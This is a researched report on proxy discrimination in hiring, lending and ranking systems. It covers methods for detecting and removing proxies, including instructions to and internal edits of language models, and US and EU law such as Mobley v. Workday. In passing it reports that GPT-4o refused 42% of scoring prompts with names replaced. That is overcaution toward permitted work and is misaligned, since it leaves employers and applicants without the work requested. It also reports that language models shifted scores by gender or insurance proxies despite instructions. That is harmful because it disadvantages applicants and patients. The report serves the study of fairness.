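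Claude did take insurance into account. When the researchers changed a patient's insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and made Medicaid predictive enough to justify a 10-point shift, Claude's choices shifted by 40 points. The near-zero average therefore doesn't show that the field is safe in every prompt.

Accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model relied on proxies. Claude ranked 27.3% of pairs wrongly after one set of examples and 25.8% after another, but its reliance on the useless proxies was +10 points in the first case and −8 in the second. A model can rank a pair wrongly because it misjudged the clinical fields, or correctly while relying on a useless proxy, so the error rate doesn't show which fields caused the errors. Accuracy can also improve without any change in the model's behaviour. Qwen's accuracy rose by 15 points as the proxies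 became predictive, but 12 of those points came from scoring the same choices against a new correct ranking.

### When nobody has recorded race or sex

Nearly all these methods need to know who belongs to which group. American lenders must collect race for mortgages, but the law generally bars them from asking about it for other loans. Auditors therefore often estimate it. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, examine the most common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with their address. For a person with surname *s* in place *g*, the probability of belonging to race *r* is proportional to

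P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*).

Suppose 60% of the people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and that a neighbourhood contains one in 10,000 of the country's white residents and five in 10,000 of its Black residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for Black, so someone with that surname who lives there has a 2.0 / 2.6 = 77% chance of being Black. A later version of the method adds first names. Both versions assume that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, an assumption that fails when relatives live near each other.

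Errors in these estimates usually make the measured gap between groups too small. Suppose Black drivers pay $100 a year more for car insurance than white drivers. If 80% of the people labelled Black and 10% of those labelled white are actually Black, the measured gap is only $80 − $10 = $70. But the method is also better at recognising Black drivers who live in mostly Black areas. If insurance costs more there, the people it labels Black pay more than Black drivers in general, and the measured gap can be too large. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to local insurance prices and found that both effects can occur. Earlier studies of mortgages also disagree about the direction of the error.

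If an auditor uses addresses to estimate race and assigns each person the most likely one, they may label nearly everyone in a neighbourhood that is 60% Black as Black. Postcode will then look like a much stronger proxy for race than it is.

An error in one person's label may have little effect on an average, but it matters a great deal when software uses the label to move that person up or down a ranking. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested the effect of such errors on an algorithm that LinkedIn developed to make rankings representative. If women are 30% of the candidates, for example, the algorithm puts at least three in the top 10 and at least six in the top 20. They applied it to lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 start-up founders and 1,115 equestrians. They had each person's self-reported sex, and they paid workers to judge race from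 photographs. They then replaced this information with guesses from software that analyses names or faces.

The algorithm made each list close to representative when it used the original labels. The chess rankings were much less fair when it used the guesses, and one tool made the list less representative than the uncorrected ranking. That tool had labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic, so the algorithm counted them towards the Hispanic share and left actual Hispanic men with less representation than before. The equestrian list came out better overall, although most of the tools still left Asian men under-represented. A standard measure of ranking quality barely changed in the chess test, whether or not the result was fair. Ghosh and colleagues advise against giving inferred group data to such algorithms unless it is extremely accurate.

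Kilbertus proposes encryption as an alternative to guessing people's race or sex. People would submit this information in encrypted form, and a regulator and a company could jointly calculate whether a model meets a fairness criterion without the company seeing anyone's answer or the regulator seeing the model. This could make people more willing to answer, but it would still leave out those who refuse.

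## Can proxies be removed, and what does removal cost?

Suppose the call-centre retailer concludes from an audit that its formula uses employment gaps partly as a stand-in for sex. It could drop gaps from the formula, fit it differently, reorder the finished list or predict a different outcome. Some of these remedies stop the formula from using gaps as a proxy for sex, while others leave the proxy in place and only bring men's and women's results closer together.

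### Dropping or adjusting an input

The retailer can drop an input without knowing anyone's sex. This works best when one input carries most of the information about a group, as the languages line did for ethnicity in the CVs that Tan and colleagues tested. When many inputs each give a weak clue, the remaining ones take on the weight of the one that was dropped.

The retailer also loses whatever the input predicted for reasons unrelated to group membership. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) discuss commuting in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*. A reliable commute can affect how satisfied people are in a job, but discrimination has also shaped where people live and which areas have good public transport. If the retailer stopped using distance from home, it might treat ethnic groups more evenly but get worse at predicting who stays.

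Designers can keep an input but subtract each group's average from it, a method called orthogonalisation. In the retailer's records, 30% of women and 10% of men had long gaps, so a long gap would count as 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for a woman and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for a man. The adjusted input averages zero for both sexes, so it can't favour either sex on average in a formula that adds up weighted inputs. But the method requires data on every applicant's sex, and it gives a man a slightly worse score than a woman with the same record.

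In a more flexible model, this adjustment can make group membership easier to infer. Suppose the lender with two districts codes district 1 as 1 and district 2 as 0. Subtracting the group averages of 0.8 and 0.2 leaves members of A with a value of 0.2 or −0.8, and members of B with 0.8 or −0.2. Because all four values are different, a model that can treat each one separately can distinguish the groups perfectly, whereas district alone revealed a borrower's group only 80% of the time.

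### Fitting with the attribute, then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to keep a contested input and remove only its proxy effect. It has two steps:

1. Fit the formula to past records using all the inputs, including the protected attribute.
2. When scoring a new person, enter the average value of the attribute instead of that person's own.

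The first step gives the attribute its own weight, so the weights on correlated inputs don't have to include its effect. The second step gives everyone the same value for the attribute, so it can't change anyone's rank. For the lender with two districts, this cuts the weight on district from 12 points to zero.

Most real inputs are only partly proxies. Suppose that women in the retailer's records left 10 percentage points more often than men with the same gap status, and that people with long gaps left 4 points more often than others of the same sex. If the formula doesn't include sex, the weight it gives a long gap also includes part of the 10-point difference, because 75% of the people with long gaps are women, compared with about 44% of the rest. That adds 10 × 0.31 = 3.1 points to the original 4.

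| Formula | Predicted extra risk for a long gap | Women's average extra risk from gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sex left out | 7.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | 4.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Sex and gaps both left out | 0 | 0 |

The method keeps the 4 points that gaps predict among people of the same sex and removes the rest. Prince and Schwarcz suggest a similar approach, requiring firms to isolate the predictive power of "non-suspect variables". The method doesn't make results equal for men and women, because more women than men have gaps and the formula still counts gaps against people.

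Once the lender gives district no weight, every borrower scores 80, and the lender has to choose at random. Its loans are then repaid 80% of the time, down from 86% when it lent only in district 1. This case is extreme because district was the only input and worked purely as a proxy. The scores are also wrong for both groups, since A repays 90% of the time and B 70%. Pope and Sydnor's method deliberately gives up some accuracy, so a lender that needs correct estimates of its losses would have to calculate them separately.

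*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* presents a method for finding proxies in a trained model and an algorithm for removing them. The algorithm can remove only the proxies that the search finds, so weak proxies spread across the model would remain.

### Erasing a group from a representation

Many ranking systems turn a CV or photograph into a list of several hundred numbers, called a representation, and then calculate a score from it. Usually no single number stands for sex, so designers have no obvious number to delete.

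In adversarial training, one network learns to predict the protected attribute from the main network's representation, while the main network learns to do its task and make those predictions fail. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that a suitable classifier can still partly recover the attribute after this training. The training hides the attribute only from the adversary it used, and a later model may be better at finding what is left.

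Linear concept erasure comes with a proof instead. If *E′* is the representation after erasure and *Z* is the attribute, the aim is

E[*E′* | *Z* = 1] = E[*E′* | *Z* = 0].

If both groups have the same average representation, no weighted sum of the numbers in it can differ between the groups on average. A method called LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the representation. For an attribute with two values, it has to remove only one direction.

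In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase attributes from four models' representations of face photographs, then tested how well classifiers could recover them. They measured how often a classifier ranked a random person with the attribute above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for the erasure and 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs. A small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90.

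Whether the surviving group information matters depends on the scorer that uses the representation. If the scorer only adds up weighted numbers, the groups' average scores will be nearly equal, even if a neural network could still recover group information from the representation. The groups could still pass a strict cut-off at different rates if one group's scores are more spread out. If the scorer is itself a neural network, the proof doesn't guarantee nearly equal averages. *When Is a Cheap Fairness Edit Safe?* (2026) describes linear edits as practical because a company can insert one between the part of a matching system that represents people and the part that scores them, without retraining either. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how much of the group direction the edit removes.

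*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a stronger method that makes an attribute steadily harder to recover as it keeps fewer dimensions of the representation. In some cases, the accuracy of recovery falls nearly to that of random guessing. Keeping fewer dimensions also leaves less room for other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the usual choice as between linear erasure, which is provable but incomplete, and nonlinear erasure, which works better in tests but has weaker guarantees. It proposes a nonlinear method with guarantees that depend on conditions about the whole population.

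### Why erasure can distort the scores

Erasure has another drawback when the outcome is more common in one group. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would succeed in a job, and a score averages 10 points higher for people who would succeed than for those who wouldn't. Members of A will then average 2 points more than members of B. Equalising the averages without making the score less predictive requires giving members of B 2 points more than members of A who would do equally well.

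He and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the outcome and the attribute are associated, linear erasure that removes the attribute both across the whole population and among people with the same outcome also destroys the linear signal about the outcome.

They tested how hiding chest tubes, which doctors use to treat collapsed lungs, affects the detection of collapsed lungs on X-rays. After LEACE, a linear model's detection score fell from 0.91 to 0.73, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. A neural network's score fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. When He and colleagues erased information about the tube separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, the linear model kept a score of 0.87. Among patients with the same diagnosis, orthogonalisation made the tube easier for a neural network to detect than it was without any removal.

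The X-ray result may not carry over to hiring, because chest tubes are much more closely tied to collapsed lungs than sex is to staying in a job. Among the face photographs, where most of the associations were weak, erasure worsened predictions far less on average. An employer should therefore expect erasure to worsen predictions only a little when groups differ little in the outcome, and much more when they differ a lot.

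### Changing the finished ranking

Designers can also reorder the candidates without changing their scores. With two groups of equal size, they might require each group to hold at least half of the top *k* places, rounded down, for every *k*. The software fills the list from the top, taking the highest-scoring remaining candidate unless that would leave a group below its minimum.

Suppose three candidates from A have scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, and three from B have 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85. The best candidate from A comes first, second place has to go to B, and the groups continue to alternate. The average score of the top three falls from 0.890 to 0.887. If B's candidates had scored 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58, the average would have fallen to 0.797.

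A site can also split the extra exposure of first place between the groups by putting B first in half of its searches, which gives each group an average exposure of 0.55.

When the pool is large and the gap between groups is small, quotas barely lower the average score of those selected. The retailer picked the top 2,000 of 20,000 applicants from two groups whose average scores were 0.2 standard deviations apart, and 1,174 came from A and 826 from B. Equal quotas would move 174 places from A to B. The people who lose a place score only about 0.1 standard deviations more than those who replace them, since everyone affected is close to the cut-off. The average score of all 2,000 falls by less than 0.01 standard deviations. If the groups were one standard deviation apart, about 740 places would move and the average would fall by 0.2 standard deviations.

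These losses are measured by the formula's score. If the score understates how well women would do, the true loss is smaller, and the quota might even improve hiring. But a quota, like the diversity bonus in the hiring game, applies whether or not the groups really differ.

A quota also leaves the proxy in the formula. The retailer would interview more women, but it would still choose those with the highest scores, so it would favour women without long gaps. A woman who left work to look after children could remain near the bottom of the women's list.

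The software needs to know each candidate's group to apply a quota, and if it infers the groups, errors can undo the correction. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without assumptions about how these errors arise, the same inferred groups could come from a perfectly fair process or a maximally unfair one.

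### Replacing the target

None of these changes to inputs or representations corrects a target that wrongly measures what people need or do. The best evidence for replacing the target comes from Obermeyer and colleagues, who studied the system that ranked patients by cost. Adding health to the target removed most of the bias they measured.

Employers rarely have such a good substitute. Fabris and colleagues warn that errors in hiring data are most serious in the targets, because these reflect the raters' biases. Even a better target doesn't stop proxy use if it still differs between men and women for reasons the inputs don't capture.

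### Telling a language model to ignore sex

An employer that uses a commercial language model usually can't change the model's training or internal calculations. It can tell the model to ignore race and sex, or it can remove the details that reveal them.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested whether telling models to ignore gender removes its effect on their scores. They gave each of 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format 12 male and 12 female names in turn, and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored each version from 1 to 10. The versions with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. When the researchers told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name, the advantage was still 0.14 points, a change small enough that it could be due to chance.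 They tried only one wording, so a different one might work better.

Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap. The male and female versions of each CV differed only in the name, so this result was almost guaranteed. It confirms that the name caused the gap in this experiment, but it doesn't show that deleting names would be enough for real CVs, which contain other clues to gender. GPT-4o also refused to answer 42% of the prompts in which a placeholder replaced the name.

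Karvonen and Marks found that warnings against discrimination were unreliable in realistic prompts, whether they were a short reminder of the law or a detailed account of fair hiring. Despite these warnings, adding details of a real company raised the racial gap in one open model, Mistral Small 24B, from 2 to 11 percentage points. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description of its culture might be responsible, but when they deleted those phrases, the commercial models still showed similar gaps.

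### Editing the model's internal state

Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal state of open models, the lists of numbers that a model calculates as it reads. Their method works as follows for sex, and in the same way for race:

1. Run the model on invented scenarios about men and about women, and average its internal state for each.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *u* that separates the two.
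3. Find the midpoint *b* between the male and female averages along that direction.
4. Whenever the model reads a real application, move its internal state *v* to the midpoint:

*v′* = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*.

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far *v* lies along the direction. The edit sets this value to *b* for every candidate and leaves the rest of *v* unchanged. The researchers applied the edit to every piece of text at every layer of the model.

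In the realistic prompts, the edit reduced gaps in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them. When anonymous CVs mentioned an alumni network, the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Karvonen and Marks had found the race direction using explicit signals of race, but removing it also shrank this gap. This suggests the models were responding to the colleges as signals of race.

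The linear edit worked well even though linear erasure left plenty of recoverable information in the experiments on photographs. These results are compatible because the photograph experiments measured what a strong classifier could recover, while the edit tested what information the model used.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder version, which set the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

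Such edits do not always transfer to new settings. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) used university admissions decisions to locate race in a small Gemma model. Editing it during hiring decisions then reduced their bias score by 63%. Similar edits to a small LLaMA model did little in new settings, and Nguyen and Tan concluded that developers would probably have to tailor the edit to each kind of decision. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and a different method, so it isn't clear which made their edit more reliable.

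Whether race can be removed from a model may also depend on how the model stores it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found that changing race information inside a model affected its mortgage decisions. But when the researchers used a tool that breaks the model's internal state into separate features, they found none for race, which suggests that the information is spread across many features. Deleting features one at a time could therefore miss it.

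Some methods let the user choose how strongly to intervene. *DSO* (2025) presents one for models that read images as well as text, and tests it on hiring tasks with pictures of men and women. The method changes less than 0.005% of a model's parameters, and a stronger setting reduces bias further but also lowers the model's ability more. All such edits require access to the model's internal state, which providers of closed models don't normally give to employers. They also cover only the groups someone has built a direction for. Karvonen and Marks's edit, for example, wasn't designed to affect a penalty for age or disability.

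### Searching among equally accurate models

A company can also train many models and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups, because equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a job, and half of each group is qualified. One model accepts 30 men and 10 women. It rejects 15 qualified women and accepts 5 unqualified men. Another model accepts 21 men and 19 women, and its 20 mistakes are spread more evenly. Both models are right about 80 of the 100 applicants, but the selection ratio (women's acceptance rate divided by men's) is 0.33 for the first and 0.90 for the second.

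*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a company can almost certainly find a model that is about as accurate as its current one and less discriminatory, unless it already happens to have the best one. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) proves that models with smaller gaps between groups exist in most reasonable settings, but also that finding one at a given level of performance is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Practical methods can still find less discriminatory models, some of which perform no worse on new data.

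In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues measured how much simple retraining can reduce the gap in selection rates between groups. They used three public datasets on lending, employment and mortgages, and three standard kinds of model. For each combination, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models on each sample, changing only the random elements of training. The gap often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5.

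A company can't expect to gain all 20 points, since its first model is unlikely to be the worst and it won't train thousands more. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the best of 60 models would be perhaps 5 or 6 points better than an average one. Training more models after that adds little, because the 61st has only a 1 in 61 chance of beating all the earlier ones. Hays and colleagues found that by then each new model narrowed the gap by a few hundredths of a percent or less.

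They also offer a rule for when to stop. Let *U*<sub>τ</sub> be the gap of the best model after τ attempts, *c* the cost of training another model and *b* the value of reducing the gap by one unit. The company can stop once

*b* × E[*U*<sub>τ</sub> − *U*<sub>τ+1</sub>] ≤ *c*.

Nobody knows this expected gain exactly, so their algorithm calculates an upper limit from the models trained so far. A company could show that limit to a court as evidence that more retraining wouldn't help. Someone still has to set *b*, which means deciding how much a smaller gap is worth.

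Training all the models in these tests cost only about $165, but lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions of records, which makes training more expensive and probably makes the models more alike. The model with the smallest measured gap may also have achieved it partly by chance, and have a larger gap on new applicants. The search selects for smaller gaps rather than less use of proxies, so the chosen model could rely on postcode as heavily as the one it replaces.

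### When removal hurts the group it protects

Opponents of these methods argue that they make rankings less accurate and that the errors harm people. With Pope and Sydnor's method, the lender would lend to half of group B instead of a fifth. But 30% of B's borrowers would default, and a default can damage a person's credit for years. The audit by Coots and colleagues found that a model blind to sex made loans too expensive for women. Giving everyone the same average value for sex wouldn't account for women's lower risk either.

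This objection is weaker when the recorded outcome is wrong. A model that predicts hospital costs less accurately may be better at finding sick patients. It is also weaker when groups differ only slightly, as the small cost of the retailer's quota shows. An employer can't assume either condition holds, and would have to estimate who gains and who loses from the change it plans.

### Using the attribute to remove it

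Nearly all the effective methods use the protected attribute at some stage. Xiang (2022) calls using protected attributes, or proxies for them, a "technical necessity" for correcting bias.

Pope and Sydnor's method and linear erasure need the protected attribute only for people in past records. Orthogonalisation and quotas need it for everyone the system ranks, so an applicant who keeps it private may get no correction or the wrong one. Prince and Schwarcz suggest requiring companies to collect this data. Kilbertus offers a less intrusive option, which extends encrypted computation from checking models to training them. A company could then fit a model under a fairness constraint without seeing anyone's race or sex.

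### Can race be subtracted from its proxies?

In *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, Gamal argues that race can't be separated from features such as residence. This objection also applies to Pope and Sydnor's method, which treats the weight left on residence as free of race. Gamal argues that correcting the results instead doesn't avoid the difficulty, because someone then has to decide how large a gap between races is legitimate.

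A defender of the method can drop the claim that the resulting formula is free of race and make the narrower, checkable claim that postcode no longer gets weight for predicting the race people report. The method would still stop the lender from marking down everyone in district 2 because more members of B live there. It wouldn't satisfy someone who sees residence as part of race itself, and who may also object to the weight that remains on postcode.

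### The methods compared

| Method | Data or access needed | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping inputs | A list of suspect inputs | Those inputs' own effect | The same information in other inputs |
| Orthogonalisation | Group of everyone scored | Average group differences in the inputs | Patterns that a flexible model can use |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | Group of people in past records | Weight an input gains by standing in for the group | Gaps from inputs that also predict within groups |
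| Adversarial training | Group of people in training data | What the adversary could detect | What a better classifier can detect |
| Linear erasure | Group of people in the data used to fit it | Average differences that a linear scorer could use | Nonlinear information |
| Quotas or exposure limits | Group of everyone ranked | Gaps in places or attention | Proxies in the scores, including within each group |
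| New target | A better record of the outcome | Gaps caused by the old record | Real differences and proxies for them |
| Instructions to a language model | None | Little in realistic hiring prompts | Most of the gap |
| Edits to a language model | Internal access and examples for each group | Most of the gap by race or sex in the main tests | Bias against groups without a direction |
| Search among models | Group of people in test data, and computing time | Part of the gap in selection rates | Any proxies the chosen model uses |

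## What does the law require of ranking systems that disadvantage a group?

Suppose 16,000 white and 4,000 Black applicants compete for the call-centre retailer's 2,000 interviews. The formula has no data on race, but it picks 1,720 of the white applicants (10.75%) and 280 of the Black applicants (7%), so the ratio of Black to white selection rates is 0.65. In the United States, a rejected applicant could win a case over this gap without finding any proxy for race in the formula. In the European Union, the retailer might lose its main defence if such a proxy were found.

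### What an American claimant has to show

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against job discrimination based on race or sex. The Supreme Court held in 1971 that it covers disparate impact, and Congress wrote that into the statute in 1991. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) outlines the steps in a disparate impact case, of which there are up to three. The claimant must first show that a specific policy causes a significant disparity. The employer must then show that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. If it does, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

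The retailer's gap is about seven standard deviations from what chance would produce, and courts have usually accepted gaps of two or three. Naming the specific policy looks harder, because the formula combines many inputs. But the 1991 law lets a claimant treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. A model whose inputs interact seems likely to qualify, so the claimant may not need to show which input caused the harm.

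The retailer then has to prove that the formula is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It would start by showing that high scorers stay longer. The claimant could reply that staying for a year is a bad target if some managers drive Black employees out, or that the formula barely predicts who stays. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), describes the test as whether a screening device measures what the job requires (*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, 2026).

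If the retailer succeeds, the claimant must identify an alternative that serves the same purpose with less harm and that the retailer refuses to adopt. For example, an expert might refit the formula without distance from home and find that the ratio rises to 0.85 while the predictions are just as good. Retraining often produces such models, but it requires records that a rejected applicant usually doesn't have. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that companies should have to search for these alternatives themselves.

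A proxy matters more in a claim of disparate treatment, where business necessity is no defence. Under the *Feeney* test, the claimant has to show that someone chose the input because of its effect on the group. A claimant could meet that test if a manager added postcode to keep Black applicants out. If the fitting procedure gave postcode weight because of what it reveals about race, and nobody intended this, the claimant would normally have only a disparate-impact case. Most proxies in machine learning arise this way, so American law on them depends heavily on whether disparate impact survives.

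### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case is against Workday, whose software many employers use to collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that he says matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

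The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let much of the case against Workday go ahead. Workday had argued that the law covers employers and not software vendors. Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. A company that sells spreadsheets wouldn't be liable if an employer used one to filter out everyone over forty, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

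At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer agreed that the employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without liability for agents, it seemed nobody would be liable.

Mobley's CV listed Morehouse, a historically Black college, and a graduation date of 1995. Lin found it plausible that the software could detect his race and age from these. She still dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged at most that Workday knew its tools had unequal effects, which isn't enough to show intent. He can ask to bring those claims back if evidence of intent emerges. Lin allowed his disparate-impact claims over race, age and disability to proceed.

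In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people aged 40 and over can choose to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) is based on allegations, and Workday can ask her to reverse it once both sides have gathered evidence. Workday told the court that one of its tools compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low", and that employers can switch the tool off. Mobley also alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics, the games-based assessment that Bommasani and colleagues studied. Workday says it only connects employers to other companies' AI features.

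In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). In June, she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from its headquarters there.

The June ruling also allowed a disability claim that depends on proxies to proceed. Lin had dismissed an earlier version, brought by a cancer survivor with asthma, because it didn't explain how the software would disadvantage her. The plaintiffs now allege that such tools pick up gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the dispute was over whether the plaintiffs had permission to add these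 details. Lin decided that they had, but she did not find that the software uses gaps this way. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July 2026 that Workday had also failed to get permission to appeal the age question immediately. None of these rulings decides whether the tools disadvantage anyone. Workday denies that they do, and says in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its technology looks only at qualifications and that the company rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups.

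The plaintiffs can't see those tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. If other courts agree, a company could test for bias through its lawyers and keep the results from the people who need them to prove a disparity or find an alternative.

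### Federal enforcement in December 2026

Applicants like Mobley can still sue, but the federal government now opposes disparate-impact claims. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes an April 2025 executive order against enforcing these claims and the deletion of the EEOC's guidance on AI.

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and called the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of whether they likely intended them, and so push employers to make decisions based on race. Knappenberger reports that the office would presume selection procedures are job-related and require employers to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful. Claimants would have to rule out other causes of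 the gap and offer an alternative that works equally well. The retailer's formula would probably pass if it were even slightly better than chance at predicting who would stay.

According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders have published a rebuttal arguing that decades of Supreme Court decisions treat the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. They also object to the presumption that selection procedures are job-related. The 1991 law supports them on this point because it puts the burden of proving job-relatedness on the employer. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts, so the retailer could lose even if it cited the opinion.

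Agencies have acted on the opinion, though. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, cited it when removing references to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which its announcement calls "unlawful". On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in those guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. The EEOC's earlier agenda projected that the change would take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree. Liability for disparate impact under Title VII remains, as TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* points out. But the guidelines also told employers how to show that a test with an adverse impact was job-related, so employers are losing a recognised way to defend themselves.

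The EEOC also voted that day to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of companies report the demographics of their workforces (Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026)). The reports count employees, not applicants, so investigators couldn't use them to calculate a ranking's selection ratio, but could use them to find employers with surprisingly few Black staff. The EEOC has separately voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, a neutral hiring criterion that can exclude Black applicants more often than others.

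### State and city rules

States and cities have written their own rules, which differ in how much they ask of an employer.

- New York City began enforcing a law in 2023 that requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools every year. The employer has to publish selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum, so the retailer could publish its 0.65 and keep using the formula, at least as far as this law is concerned.
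- Illinois amended its Human Rights Act from January 2026 to forbid employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating. It also specifically bans using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group.
- California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They define a proxy as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected one, which is close to the simple correlation account. They also make an employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, relevant to a claim or defence.
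- Colorado passed a broader law requiring "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI. In March 2026 HR Dive reported that it was due to take effect at the end of June, after lawmakers had already postponed it once.

### When a proxy is direct discrimination in Europe

Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, a Black applicant claiming indirect discrimination would have to show that the retailer's neutral formula puts people of her ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The retailer would then have to show that it has a legitimate aim and that the formula is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. If a less harmful formula would work as well, the retailer's isn't necessary. In the United States, the claimant would have to produce that alternative herself.

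Direct discrimination by race has no such general defence. There are narrow exceptions, such as a genuine requirement of the job, but a retailer couldn't defend it by showing that its predictions are accurate. It therefore matters whether using a proxy counts as direct discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, by Weerts and colleagues, argues that an algorithm's use of a proxy can count, even if nobody intends to discriminate, when the proxy is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic.

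The Court of Justice of the European Union has applied similar reasoning to rules that people wrote. In *Hay*, a French bank gave employees leave and a bonus when they married, at a time when same-sex couples in France couldn't marry. The Court held in 2013 that this was direct discrimination based on sexual orientation, even though the rule mentioned only marriage. On this reasoning, a formula that marks down graduates of women's colleges probably discriminates directly, since everyone it marks down for that reason is a woman. A formula that marks down employment gaps probably doesn't discriminate directly, because a quarter of the people with long gaps in the retailer's records were men.

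Race is harder, because few inputs are so closely linked to it. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked for extra identification from customers born outside the EU and a few other European countries. The Court found no discrimination by ethnic origin, because a person's country of birth doesn't by itself establish their ethnicity. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read easily. The Court said this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. It didn't matter that some people in the district, including the shopkeeper who complained, weren't Roma.

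A model that learns to mark down a postcode fits neither of these cases well. It has no reasons like the electricity company's, and the postcode isn't inextricably linked to ethnicity. A combination of inputs that identifies race 98% of the time comes much closer to such a link, but it is unclear whether a court would accept a link that is merely very strong. Until a court does, most claimants would be safer arguing indirect discrimination too.

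### The EU AI Act

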